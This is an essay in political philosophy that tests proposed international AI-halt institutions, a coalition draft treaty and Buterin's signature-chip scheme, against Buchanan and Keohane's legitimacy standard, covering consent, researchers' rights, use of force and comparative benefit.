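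Buchanan and Keohane's discussion of integrity is a better starting point. They presume an institution illegitimate if its procedures predictably undermine the goals meant to justify it. Their example is the Security Council, whose decision-making process may leave it unable to stop large-scale violations of human rights. Someone who knew the Council's rules and its members' interests could have predicted this before its first meeting. The same kind of prediction is possible for a draft. Buterin wants a halt of one to two years, but any one of his three bodies could keep refusing to sign after that, and the signature rule alone would not end the halt.

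Drafts also contain evidence about openness. Buchanan and Keohane observe that outsiders can often tell that an institution is withholding information even when they can't tell what it has done wrong. They compare the outsider to someone buying a used car from a seller who won't let a mechanic inspect it. A draft charter can show, before the institution exists, whether its officials will be allowed to refuse questions. If it lets them stop the world's AI hardware without ever disclosing their reasons to outsiders, a reader already has reason to distrust the institution.

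Keohane's revision adds the direction of change as a criterion. An institution that performs worse today but can improve may be more legitimate in the long run than a better one that cannot. Readers can check a draft for scheduled reviews, ways of amending the rules, and limits on who may amend them. The limits are important because changes can also make the rules worse. The power to lower a FLOP threshold quickly would let the coalition keep its rules up to date as algorithms improve, but it would also let a careless or captured official ban harmless work.

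| Part of the standard | What a record would show | What a reader can check in a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Ongoing consent | Whether democratic states continue to support the body | Who must join, and whether members can review their decision or leave |
| Minimal moral acceptability | Whether it persists in serious injustice | Whether using its powers as written would violate basic rights |
| Comparative benefit | What it achieves compared with the alternatives | Whether it could stop the training it targets, and at what cost |
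| Institutional integrity | Whether its conduct matches its professed goals and procedures | Whether its procedures would predictably defeat its goals |
| Epistemic virtues | Whether it informs and answers outsiders | What it must publish, and who can challenge its terms |

Comparative benefit is the hardest of these to judge on paper. Scherz notes that people can assess feasibility much more easily in retrospect. For example, once women have had the vote, no government can plausibly claim that universal suffrage is impossible. She therefore lets an alternative undermine an existing institution's legitimacy only if it is clearly feasible, meaning that a particular agent would very probably succeed in creating it within a particular time. Neither halt design comes close to meeting this test, since Scher and colleagues themselves wrote in 2026 that the political will was lacking. One can still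 compare the designs with each other and with having no halt authority, but a better plan alone doesn't yet make present arrangements illegitimate.

A draft can fail the standard before the body begins work if even one clause authorises serious injustice or a procedure is bound to defeat its own purpose. At best, a draft can receive a conditional verdict that the body would be legitimate if its officials behaved as the text requires. That verdict is worth more if the officials can build up a track record before they are given their most dangerous powers.

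The coalition draft has an advantage here that its designers may not have intended. Because robust on-chip controls would take years to develop, the coalition would have to work through inspections first. Member states could see how it treated developers and handled evidence before deciding whether to give it a remote switch. The bodies Buterin proposes would hold their main power from the first week. Even a hundred weeks of signatures would show only that their staff signed on time, and there would be no real evidence of how they used the power to halt until they first used it.

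## Ongoing consent of democratic states

The Complex Standard starts with the ongoing consent of democracies, whose voters can remove their governments. Buchanan and Keohane call this consent the "democratic channel of accountability" and count only democracies with a credible record on their own citizens' rights. An institution without this consent is presumptively illegitimate, because imposing rules on a democratic people against its will normally violates its right to govern itself. That right does not extend to persecuting minorities, so the consent of a democracy whose majority does so does not count.

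The presumption does not require every democracy to agree. Switzerland, for example, stayed out of the UN until 2002. If a democracy fighting an unjust war opposed an institution meant to restrain such wars, its opposition would hardly discredit the institution. Buchanan and Keohane set no minimum number or share of democracies, so the reasons for a refusal matter as well as the number of refusals. A democracy that rejected a halt because its army wanted a superintelligent weapon would resemble the one fighting an unjust war, but one that stayed out because two foreign governments held all the votes would have a complaint about the authority itself.

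Even wide democratic consent would not be enough to make the authority legitimate. Democracies tend to be richer than other states, so an institution that answers only to them may neglect the world's poorest people. Consent also counts for less when states had little choice but to give it, or when many steps separate the voter from the official.

### Joining under pressure

Most accounts of consent require it to be substantially voluntary. Buchanan and Keohane doubt that a weak democracy's consent to join the World Trade Organization meets this requirement, since staying out would seriously harm it. They point to the Uruguay Round of trade talks (1986–1994), in which poor countries' alternatives were so unattractive that their consent was merely nominal.

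Suppose Brazil favoured a halt but stayed out because it disliked the coalition draft's Executive Council. Under Article VI, any request it made to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them would face a presumption of denial. Sellers in member states would also need the Coalition Technical Body's authorization to send Brazil other advanced chips, a category that starts at the 28-nanometre process and so includes modern smartphone processors. Scher and colleagues mention economic sanctions for states that need a stronger incentive. If Brazil trained a model above the coalition's threshold anyway, Article XII would let members sabotage the project or, as a last resort, destroy the hardware.

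If Brazil signed under pressure, its signature would be poor evidence of its consent. The drafters have a serious reason for the pressure, since a state that buys chips and refuses inspection could defeat the halt, but that reason does not make Brazil's agreement voluntary. The coalition's right to give Brazil orders would therefore have to come mostly from something other than the signature.

The draft contains a possible remedy, though Scher and colleagues suggest it only for Taiwan. Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues would like Taiwan to accept inspections under a halt agreement in the same way, without being a party. If any democracy could accept inspection without joining, and buy chips on the same terms as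 members, a decision to join would be better evidence of consent. Objectors would still have to obey the thresholds, but could do so without endorsing the people who set them.

### Who decides in the coalition draft

A democracy that joined would next face the problem of delegation. Voters choose a legislature, which supports a government, which appoints delegates, who oversee an international staff. Buchanan and Keohane think that voters' influence becomes merely nominal somewhere along such a chain, even within a modern state, and a global institution makes the chain longer.

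Danish voters could not hold the authority accountable through the officials they elect. The Council, which controls policy, the budget and the choice of Director-General, begins with the United States and China as its only members. Its own initiatives need consensus, and either member can veto a decision of the Technical Body. Denmark's elected officials could not dismiss the American and Chinese inspectors who rule on a Danish laboratory's training run, or outvote the governments that sent them.

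The Council may invite other members to its debates and show them sensitive information, but it chooses whom to invite, and those invited cannot vote. Democracies outside the Council, such as Denmark, also could not withhold funding, because only Council members pay for the regular budget. The US Congress would be the only democratic legislature able to do so.

American voters would keep a real link to the authority through their government's veto, but that veto could only block changes. The United States could stop a new threshold, but without China's agreement it could not raise an existing one or, presumably, recall a Director-General. China could also veto ending the halt. Because the agreement has unlimited duration, China's undemocratic government could keep the ban in force even if forty democratic legislatures all concluded that the danger had passed.

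Scher and colleagues expect the Council to add states with significant power or leverage over AI, and they leave the choice of states to negotiation. The Netherlands, where ASML builds its lithography machines, might therefore have a better chance of a seat than a much larger democracy without a chip industry. That may be realistic bargaining, but it allocates seats by what a government can withhold, with little regard for how many people it represents.

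### Amendment and withdrawal

A state without a vote might still consent to an agreement if the rules stayed as they were when it signed, or if it could leave when they changed. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect once the Council agrees. The Council must circulate its proposal with an explanation. Other members may send recommendations, but the Council need not adopt them. According to the drafters' commentary, such revisions require "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires the support of two parties. All members may attend a review conference every three years, but the conference has no stated power to change anything.

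Article XV allows a state to withdraw if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. This wording is standard in arms control, and the twelve months' notice is no longer than the Outer Space Treaty requires, but the conditions on withdrawal are much less usual. During the year of notice, the departing state must surrender or disable every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. After withdrawing, it can still be subject to protective actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond the precedents they could readily find. They also describe stronger options they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters.

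The withdrawal terms are meant to stop a state from joining, building up a chip industry under the treaty's protection, and then leaving to race for superintelligence. This worry is sound and has some precedent in North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But if a country that leaves loses nearly all its AI hardware and is still barred from training large models, governments will stay whether or not they approve, so their continued membership is very weak evidence of continued consent.

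### Fair agreement or good judgment

The philosopher Thomas Christiano holds that consent gives an international rule full legitimacy only when states agree under free and fair conditions. As Lefkowitz (2016) explains in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, Christiano wants lawmaking to treat people publicly as equals. This requires democracy among people whose interests are deeply intertwined, as in a single country. Between countries, he prefers a "Fair Democratic Association", in which democratic states negotiate treaties and can refuse them. The right to refuse keeps any country from becoming a permanent minority under other countries' laws.

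Christiano would welcome institutions that met the Complex Standard, but he denies that meeting it would make their rule legitimate. Meeting the standard might give people reason to expect tolerable results and often to go along with the institutions, but not a reason to comply with decisions they thought wrong. A halt authority needs people to have that kind of reason.

Lefkowitz thinks this rejects good institutions because they are imperfect. People judging for themselves what they owe to foreigners are also biased, and politicians know little about foreigners' interests and have strong incentives to favour their own voters. An institution can be far from ideal and still judge better than they do. When it does, he argues, they have a duty to defer to it, even in some cases where they think it is mistaken. The Complex Standard supplies evidence that officials are making a good-faith effort.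 Without that evidence, the people under their rule would have no reason to trust them.

This could apply to a government whose largest company insisted that its next training run was harmless, since an inspectorate with no stake in the company might well be the better judge. But the coalition draft makes the two governments with the most at stake in AI the final judges, and Lefkowitz warns that an institution that fails part of the standard may rightly be suspected of serving powerful states. His summary of the standard also omits democratic consent, so his defence shows at most that the other parts can create a duty to defer.

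He is more helpful on when states may refuse a common rule. Two countries that can treat each other justly without a trade treaty are free to decline one, but they may not reject rules against aggressive war or rules that allocate responsibility for cross-border pollution, because those rules protect other people from what they do. A training run that could kill people everywhere looks more like pollution than trade. If the danger is real, a democracy has no right to refuse every rule against such runs, and pressing it to accept one is easier to defend.

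That helps the coalition less than it might seem. Christiano holds that fair agreement is enough only where states are free to refuse. Where states must submit and all have roughly the same at stake, his principle calls for an equal say in making the rules. Lefkowitz thinks climate policy may be one of the very few global matters that meet these conditions, and a risk of human extinction would surely be another. A stronger argument for binding Brazil without its consent therefore also strengthens Brazil's claim to a vote.

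### Ten of forty ask to leave

Suppose forty rights-respecting democracies join the coalition, and ten of them give notice of withdrawal in the fourth year of the halt. Because the presumption does not require unanimity, a defender of the authority could argue that democratic consent continues with the remaining thirty, three-quarters of the original members.

The count is less reassuring given the terms of exit. The ten states must object strongly, since they are asking to leave even though they will lose their large clusters and still be unable to train. The thirty may be content, or they may have read Article XV and decided to keep quiet. Population could also matter, because the ten might have more inhabitants than the thirty if India were among them.

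The ten countries' reasons for leaving would matter most. If they want to resume large training runs because they think the risk is worth taking, the others can answer that the risk falls on everyone. That justifies stopping the runs, but it doesn't obviously justify removing the chips on which the ten countries' hospitals run existing models, provided inspectors can still verify how those chips are used. If the ten accept the halt but believe the Council has been granting itself exceptions, their departure is evidence that the democratic channel has failed, and the silence of thirty other members is weak evidence against this.

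A fairer exit clause would let a state leave the organization while remaining bound by the ban. The state would lose its seat at conferences and its part in the coalition's other work, but it would keep its chips as long as it accepted inspection and stayed below the thresholds. The drafters could object that a country that has just quit may expel the inspectors next. The coalition could require the chips to be removed if a state expelled inspectors, rather than when it left. This would give a cheater a longer head start than the present text does, and how much longer would depend on how quickly the coalition could act.

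### Three signatures and their owners

Under Vitalik Buterin's signature scheme, legislatures would presumably have to require the extra security chip, so each would have to consent by vote before the scheme applied to local hardware. Withdrawing that consent would be harder. If a parliament repealed its law during a halt, the machines already in its data centres would still need three signatures to run. The repeal would exempt only hardware bought later, from manufacturers willing to leave out the chip.

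The rest then depends on which three bodies sign, and the existing candidates differ greatly in whom they admit. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen institutions and agreements on AI as of June 2026. Western-led bodies mostly select members by shared values or capability. The UN's AI dialogue and scientific panel are open to all states. WAICO, which China proposed in 2025 with headquarters in Shanghai, is also designed to be open to all states.

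A diplomat looking for balance might choose the UN, WAICO and the American-led International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Since the chips would need all three signatures to keep running, democracies that controlled only the Network could start a halt but could not prevent or end one by themselves. WAICO could also halt every participating data centre in Europe. Guey and colleagues found that WAICO still had no specified budget or decision rules, so it was unclear whose votes would decide whether it signed. Three bodies made up mainly of democracies, such as the Network, the OECD and the Council of Europe, would satisfy this part of the standard far better, but would give China little reason to install the chips.

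The voting rule inside each body matters as much as its membership. If a body with forty members needed consensus to sign, any one member could halt the world's industrial AI hardware. If it signed automatically unless a majority objected, a halt would need broad support in at least one body. The second rule is closer to consent, but a halt would take longer to start.

### Repairs and their cost in speed

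Scher and colleagues defend a small Council, arguing that an agreement is most responsive and flexible when few parties have to approve changes. This is a good argument against giving states vetoes but a weaker one against giving them seats, as a simple calculation shows. Assume that each government would independently support a sensible change nine times in ten.

| Council | Rule for adopting a change | Chance that it passes |
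|---|---|---|
| United States and China | Both agree | 81% |
| Ten members | All agree | 35% |
| Ten members | United States, China and any five of the other eight agree | 81% |

Real governments influence one another, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, adding eight members would barely reduce responsiveness if they had votes but no individual vetoes, and it took four of them to block a change. Urgent decisions would hardly suffer because the Director-General has emergency power over thresholds. But a wider Council might need more than thirty days to confirm a change, since that is little time for ten governments to agree.

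Deciding how to distribute the votes is harder. Votes in proportion to chips or contributions would reproduce the pattern that Buchanan and Keohane criticize at the World Bank, which has long been highly accountable to its biggest donors. The political theorist Laura Valentini would give people a say in proportion to their stakes, so that Bangladeshis, for example, would have more influence over climate policy than Britons. Lefkowitz replies that both have an equal interest in what the limit should be, even if they would choose different limits. Stakes in a halt are ambiguous in the same way. Everyone shares the risk of extinction, but Taiwan would lose more chip sales than Portugal, and a country with few doctors might lose more from delayed medical AI. Giving the rest of the coalition equal votes in electing the eight additional members would at least avoid the need to measure these losses.

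Reserving those eight seats for democracies would fit the Complex Standard best. But it would also impose the kind of values test that China's proposals for AI governance deliberately leave out, and China could veto the amendment. Buchanan and Keohane suggest in a note that states might periodically reaffirm the treaty that created an institution. This would avoid the obstacle because each democracy could hold the vote at home. Legislatures could vote before each three-year conference without slowing decisions between conferences.

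Such a rule could not require unanimity. If each of forty legislatures were 95 percent likely to approve, the chance that all forty would approve is only about 13 percent. A three-quarters requirement would be safer, and the coalition would exactly meet it in the case of the ten departing democracies. The rule would also need to cover what happens if the vote fails. If the whole ban lapsed on a known date, developers could prepare to start training the next morning. It would be better for the Council to lose its power to make new rules while the existing ban stayed in force for a fixed period of renegotiation. Under the present Article XV, the votes would be little evidence of consent, because legislators who expected their country to lose its chips if they voted no would be under the same pressure as when they joined.

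## Minimal moral acceptability

Minimal moral acceptability is the Complex Standard's criterion for how an institution treats people. An institution fails it by persisting in serious injustice, which for Buchanan and Keohane is mainly the violation of human rights. The criterion is separate from consent because states can agree to injustice. For example, forty democracies could freely agree to a halt and, in the same treaty, agree to imprison AI researchers without trial. Their consent would not make the imprisonment acceptable.

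They base human rights on basic interests. Following Joseph Raz, they say that a right consists of duties and entitlements that protect somebody's interest. Anyone who claims that a right exists has to identify the interest, argue that it is important enough to impose duties, explain why other people owe those duties to the right's holder, and show that the interest would be much safer if people fulfilled those duties. Human rights are the rights whose duties give especially important protection to basic human interests, given the standard threats to those interests.

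Theorists who take this approach disagree about the full list of human rights, so Buchanan and Keohane require respect only for the rights that all these theorists accept: physical security, liberty and subsistence. Liberty here means at least freedom from slavery, servitude and forced occupations. Free expression, privacy and scientific freedom are not on this minimal list. Buchanan and Keohane think it might be hard at present to justify a longer list for every global institution, but they expect the requirements to rise as people become clearer about what human rights include.

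The protections each right requires can also change, because threats change. Everyone has an interest in physical security, but once a society has police and courts, protecting that interest requires due process, since police and courts can themselves harm people. A halt authority would also create new threats. Under Vitalik Buterin's signature scheme, people's safety might come to depend on three international bodies signing a file every week, and the right to physical security would then have to include some protection against a missing signature.

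### Persistent wrongs and dumped duties

Counting only persistent violations makes sense because every court system convicts some innocent people, and if one wrongful conviction destroyed legitimacy, no government would be legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane want judgments of legitimacy to tell people whether to reform an institution or reject it, and a single injustice rarely settles that. Suppose an inspector beat a researcher, and the authority dismissed him, helped to prosecute him and compensated the victim. The authority would have committed an injustice, but it would be persisting in it only if officials knew about such beatings and kept sending the same inspector.

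A rule can make an injustice persist without any misconduct. If a treaty required members to imprison researchers without a hearing, the violations would continue even if every official followed the treaty.

The criterion forbids violations but does not require good works. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", which means arbitrarily assigning a duty to an institution because it has the resources and nobody else is doing the job. For example, a coalition with a register of nearly every large chip cluster would be well placed to find idle chips for malaria researchers. Anyone who claimed it had a duty to do so would need to explain why that duty fell on the coalition rather than on health ministries, drug companies or rich governments. Without such an argument, the coalition's failure to help would not be an injustice, even if no other body could help. Dumping the duty on it would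 also distract from working out how to share the burden fairly.

This defence covers only what an institution fails to provide, not what it takes away or stops other people from providing. A halt authority would do a good deal of both.

### How the coalition draft treats researchers

Article VIII of the coalition draft restricts research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the halt harder to verify. This includes better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and better AI chips. A Research Controls division within the Coalition Technical Body sorts this research into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and banned research, which they must prevent. Members also may not fund, host, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal as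 long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

Article IX requires each member to set penalties for restricted research. The division may also arrange for American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top conferences, so they think it may be feasible to track a large share of the best researchers.

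Scher (2026), one of the drafters, has since explained in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* why monitoring computing hardware would not be enough. He cites a finding that around half of the innovations behind two prominent models took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The 28 ways he lists to verify a research ban include rewards for whistleblowers, search warrants, sting operations, polygraphs, monitoring software on work devices and review before publication. He warns that, without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use such measures for political repression and to suppress legitimate research.

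| Measure | Effect on the minimal list | Rights outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on some research | None, unless governments also assign people to jobs | Scientific freedom |
| Ban on publishing and teaching it | None directly | Free expression, academic freedom |
| Interviews | Liberty and physical security, if officials detain or threaten people | Privacy |
| Employment monitoring | Liberty, if governments use it to control where people work | Privacy |
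| Severe penalties | Liberty and physical security, if trials are unfair or sentences extreme | Expression, where the offence is publishing |
| Switching off hardware | Physical security and subsistence, if essential services stop | Property |
| Military action | Physical security | Property |

Barring someone from one occupation does not force her into another. A researcher who could no longer improve general-purpose models could still work on robots or medical scans, or leave the field. The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite differ sharply in how they treat scientists' liberty. The International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work, and a similar offer to AI researchers would respect their liberty. The Alsos Mission, by contrast, captured German nuclear scientists during the Second World War. A peacetime authority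 that held researchers because of what they knew would violate the minimal list.

The interviews need more protection than the draft gives them. A Chinese dissident who took refuge in Canada and works in machine learning could face officials of the government she fled. The draft allows her "home state" to oversee the interview to prevent misconduct but doesn't require it to, and the term could mean the country that issued her passport.

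Lie detection also shows why due process matters here. If officials tested 20,000 researchers, 20 of whom were breaking the rules, with a test that caught 80 percent of offenders and wrongly flagged 10 percent of everyone else, they would flag 16 offenders and about 2,000 innocent people. A government that treated a flag as proof would mostly punish innocent people. Scher acknowledges that scientists have not established polygraphs as reliable screening tools, and he suggests using weak signals only to prompt further investigation.

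The minimal list does not cover restrictions on speech, and a reader might fairly count this against it, because people who cannot speak freely have trouble exposing other abuses. That argument is fairly weak for the recipe for an algorithm but strong for an article arguing that the halt should end. Article VIII forbids governments to "encourage" banned research, and the drafters intend states to prevent others from doing the listed activities too, so a hostile official could apply "encourage" to a newspaper column. Democratic law offers little guidance even on the technical cases. In 1979 the US government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy was constitutional.

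### A researcher publishes an algorithm

If a doctoral student in Toronto discovered how to train general-purpose models with a seventh of the usual computation and posted the method online, an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would need about three and a half months, instead of two years, to train a model as capable as one at the ban's threshold. Nobody could withdraw the method once others had copied it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced training computation by about the same factor.

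The drafters therefore have a serious reason to forbid publication, and punishing it need not violate the minimal list. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 already allows fines and imprisonment for disclosing nuclear secrets. But the student must have had a fair chance to obey. The Director-General can also use his thirty-day emergency power to change the boundaries of restricted research. If he banned her topic on Monday night and she posted her paper on Tuesday morning, she could be imprisoned for breaking a rule she could not have known about. A trial would not help her if the law did not accept her ignorance as a defense.

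Article IX calls for penalties that are both proportionate to the violation and sufficient to deter it, and these aims can conflict. If the police catch only one offender in twenty, a penalty has to be about twenty times as severe to carry the same expected punishment as one that is certain. Secret research is hard to detect, so deterrence favours long sentences. Scher and colleagues write that penalties may need to be severe. They cite the punishment of treason as a precedent, though perhaps not a directly applicable one, and suggest that states consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity.

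None of this justifies a severe sentence for the student. She published under her own name, and the authorities would catch nearly everyone who did that. A modest penalty would therefore deter most such authors, and a twenty-year sentence would do her grave harm for little added deterrence.

The coalition would not try her itself, and a single unfair trial would seem to be the Canadian government's injustice. But the Technical Body would have defined the offence, and its inspectors might have supplied the evidence. If they kept supplying evidence to a government whose courts convicted every defendant, the coalition would share responsibility for a persistent injustice. Buchanan and Keohane cite the UN Security Council's blacklists as global rules that harm individuals, and those also rely on national governments to carry them out.

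### A medicine arrives late

A halt could also prevent developers from training a general-purpose model that would have found a cancer treatment five years before anyone else. If the treatment saved 10,000 lives a year, 50,000 people would die because of the delay. Their relatives might well accuse the authority of a serious injustice.

The charge of duty dumping applies to only part of the relatives' accusation. The authority has no duty to discover cancer drugs just because it oversees computers that could help, but the relatives' complaint is that it stopped someone else from discovering one. A man who blocks an ambulance cannot excuse himself by saying he had no duty to drive the patient to hospital. Buchanan and Keohane also cite the World Trade Organization's patent policies on essential medicines as an example of how global rules can hurt people, and those policies also restrict what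 others may supply.

A comparison with drug regulators supports the authority more. Regulators delay medicines whenever they make a company finish its safety trials, and some patients die waiting. Most people don't think this violates the patients' rights, provided the trials have a reasonable purpose. Patients also have no right to have developers endanger everyone else's life to find a cure. If the training run really was too dangerous, the lives lost by stopping it are a terrible harm, and they belong in the comparison of benefits and harms.

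The delay becomes an injustice when protecting other people doesn't require it. A ban on a model that could read tumour scans and do little else would deprive patients of its benefits without protecting anyone. The drafters have mostly avoided this, since Article VIII encourages medical applications and the Technical Body can exempt them from the training limits. But the United States or China could veto an exemption without giving a reason. If either blocked harmless medical models year after year to protect its drug industry, the coalition would fail the criterion.

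The length of a halt matters for the same reason. In *d/acc*, Buterin writes that the harm of delaying technology and growth is hard to overstate. On the figures above, a two-year pause under his scheme would result in 20,000 deaths, and a thirty-year halt under the coalition draft would result in 300,000. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that most proposals plan for an end because broad restrictions forgo benefits. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting their restrictions, including a years-long record of success in solving alignment problems, but leave the details open. If an authority kept the ban after the danger had passed, it could no longer claim to be protecting anyone, and the delay would then become an injustice.

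### A hospital loses its computing

A hospital in Lyon might use industrial AI hardware to detect strokes on emergency scans. If one of the three bodies refused to sign under the signature scheme, the machines would stop within a week, and a patient could die of a stroke that the software would have detected.

The authority can't use duty dumping as a defence here, because it has removed a protection the hospital already relied on rather than refused the patient's family a new benefit. This is closer to cutting off the hospital's electricity than to declining to build it a power station.

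The family would still have to show persistence. The bodies would decide every week whether to continue the halt, so it would not be a single event, though it might look like one. If a body heard about the deaths in the first week and still withheld its signature in the second and third, it would be continuing a policy whose victims it knew about. It could not help the hospital without restarting everyone else's hardware.

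Buterin's defenders can fairly reply that hospitals managed before AI and that the scheme exempts consumer hardware. If a hospital's doctors could still read scans, perhaps with a smaller model running on exempt computers, it might suffer only some delay. The violation would then depend on whether anyone had prepared for a halt. When legislators first required the security chip, they could also require hospitals to have a fallback, and could pay for it where hospitals were poor. If they did neither, the scheme would expose patients to a danger that its designers could have foreseen.

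Manufacturers could also make a class of medical machines without the chip. This would fit the scheme because the exemption would depend on the type of hardware, as it does for consumer devices. Officials could not grant it as a favour. However, somebody might combine the machines. A thousand hospital clusters, each as powerful as 16 H100s, would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than a day if they worked together perfectly. The machines would therefore need strict limits on networking, and probably inspections.

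Hospitals would be safer under the coalition draft, which lets them keep using existing models under supervision. But operators would have to power down hardware when verification falls short, with no exception for essential services. Inspectors could instead stay on site while a hospital moved its work to a facility they could monitor.

### Force against a data centre

A government outside the coalition might begin a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a data centre at the edge of a city, then ignore sanctions and refuse inspection. Under Article XII, a coalition member could sabotage the run, seize the chips or bomb the building. The technicians, cleaners and neighbours would have a right to physical security whether or not their government had agreed to anything.

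Force does not always violate that right. Most people accept that defenders may use necessary and proportionate force against a lethal threat, and Article XII imposes both conditions. It also calls for milder measures first except in emergencies, requires the attacker to state publicly what would end the action, and rules out annexation and regime change.

Other provisions weaken these limits. Article XII requires credible evidence that the target is pursuing superintelligence, but Article II requires members to assume this aim whenever a developer exceeds the training limits without authorization. If a drug company trained a protein model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and no permit, proof of the training run would also count as proof that it was pursuing superintelligence. The proportionality condition should still keep anyone from bombing the company, but the evidence requirement would not protect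 it.

Members must minimise harm to civilians and essential services where practical, but "subject to mission requirements". A commander could read this as permission to accept any number of deaths that the mission required, which would defeat the proportionality condition. Scher and colleagues believe that data centres can probably be shut down without much collateral damage. If they are right, they would lose little by deleting the phrase. They also want members to avoid housing AI chips with other computers, to make verification easier. This separation would also make an attack on the chips less likely to destroy a hospital's records.

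An attacker could often cut the power or warn the staff to leave before striking. A warning might give the operators time to copy the partly trained model, so it should be short, but this is rarely a reason to give no warning. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. Since the Council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block any finding against itself. If the Council repeatedly failed to condemn unlawful strikes for this reason, the coalition would be persisting in them.

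### Would superintelligence be worse?

Scher and colleagues' general reply to objections like these is that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous than their agreement. They concede that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and centralise AI hardware. But they argue that the present course is a greater threat to freedom, because it would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

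Both claims may be true, but they compare the agreement with its alternatives, so they belong to the criterion of comparative benefit. Minimal moral acceptability concerns what the institution itself does to people. A 10 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. If officials could weigh that figure against their own violations, they could torture every AI researcher in the world and still meet the criterion. It would then protect nobody when the danger was great, which is when officials would be most tempted to abuse people. Officials also have duties to the researcher in their custody, and they do not fulfill those duties by making everyone else safer.

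The danger helps determine what counts as a violation. Quarantine confines people who have done nothing wrong, but the risk of infection distinguishes it from false imprisonment. Similarly, the danger from superintelligence may justify penalising someone for knowingly publishing a banned algorithm, or destroying a data centre as a last resort. But it cannot make it fair to convict someone without a hearing. An authority that could not work without such convictions would fail the criterion, and its defenders would need a separate argument that the alternative was bad enough to excuse the failure.

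### Safeguards that would be enough

MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that its authors are not policy experts and may have made some foolish mistakes. It therefore seems fair to treat the missing protections as gaps that negotiators could fill.

Researchers mainly need due process. Governments should punish a researcher only if the Research Controls division had already published the ban and prosecutors can prove that the researcher knew of it or deliberately avoided finding out. An emergency change could block publication immediately but carry no criminal penalty until researchers had received notice. Scher suggests that researchers in high-risk fields register their plans in advance. If the division approved a plan, nobody should go to prison for following it. Article IX also provides for a secure way to report accidental discoveries, and a promise not to prosecute people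 who use it would encourage reporting.

The accused would need an independent court, a lawyer, access to the evidence and a way to appeal. A public trial could spread the algorithm the law was meant to contain, so security-cleared lawyers might have to examine it in a closed hearing. The Technical Body should withhold evidence from governments that don't provide fair trials. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, issue warrants for searches. The same judge could approve interviews with researchers, and an official from the country where the researcher lives should always attend.

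A narrow scope would reduce the number of people who need these protections. The ban should not cover arguments about the halt, and monitoring should be limited to work devices. Scher prefers automated checks that pass only suspicious cases to a human reviewer. He also expects AI systems to do much more of the research in the future, and intensive monitoring raises fewer objections when applied to machines than to people.

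Essential services should keep running under supervision until they have a working substitute, and a Council member that vetoes a medical exemption should have to give a safety reason. Before using force, members should need evidence that a project is dangerous, not just that it lacks a permit, and the force should be proportionate whatever the mission requires. A state that orders an attack should have no vote in the review of it.

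With these changes, the coalition draft would meet the criterion on paper, although it would still restrict speech, privacy and science more than most democracies are used to. The signature scheme needs less revision because it doesn't regulate researchers. But hospitals must have their fallback or exempt machines before any signing body first refuses to sign.

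## Comparative benefit

Comparative benefit has two requirements. An institution must provide goods that people could not otherwise obtain, and there must be no feasible and acceptable alternative that would do significantly better without excessive transition costs. A halt authority could meet the first requirement and fail the second if it made people a little safer but a less intrusive body would make them significantly safer.

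Buchanan and Keohane's word "significantly" allows an institution to meet this standard even if it is slightly worse than a rival, partly because stability is itself valuable. But if officials could easily make an institution more effective and never do, they are probably either incompetent or not serious about its purpose. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the UN Commission on Human Rights, which Libya chaired in 2003.

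### When a halt beats a weaker body

An example with invented numbers shows how the two limbs work. Suppose that without any new body the chance of an AI catastrophe is p. A halt authority would remove half of this risk but add one percentage point of its own, because officials might abuse their power or governments might fight over it. A weaker body would remove a tenth of the risk and add nothing. The chance of catastrophe would then be p/2 + 1% under the authority and 0.9p under the weaker body. The authority does better if

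p/2 + 1% < 0.9p

This requires 0.4p to exceed 1%, so p must exceed 2.5%.

The authority is better than no body at all once p exceeds 2%, but between 2% and 2.5% it provides less benefit than the weaker body. At p = 2.2%, for instance, the risk would be 2.1% under the authority and 1.98% under the weaker body. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that gap of 0.12 percentage points would amount to nearly ten million expected deaths, which is hard to call insignificant.

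More generally, suppose the authority removes a share a of the initial risk p but adds a risk h, while the alternative removes a smaller share b. The authority is better when p > h/(a − b). This threshold is very sensitive to a − b. If the authority removed only a fifth of the risk, p would have to exceed 10%.

### Adding the economic costs

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. To include such costs, suppose (again with invented numbers) that new AI would otherwise add one percentage point a year to world economic growth. A halt would then lower world output by about 1 percent in the first year, 2 percent in the second, and so on. In total, a two-year halt would cost 3 percent of one year's output, a ten-year halt 55 percent, and a thirty-year halt 465 percent.

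Weighing these losses against the risk of catastrophe requires an estimate of how much output people would give up to avoid one. If they would give up 20 years of world output to avoid a catastrophe that was otherwise certain, then losing 55 percent of a year's output is as bad as adding 2.75 percentage points of risk. The authority has to make up for both this loss and the one point of risk it adds.

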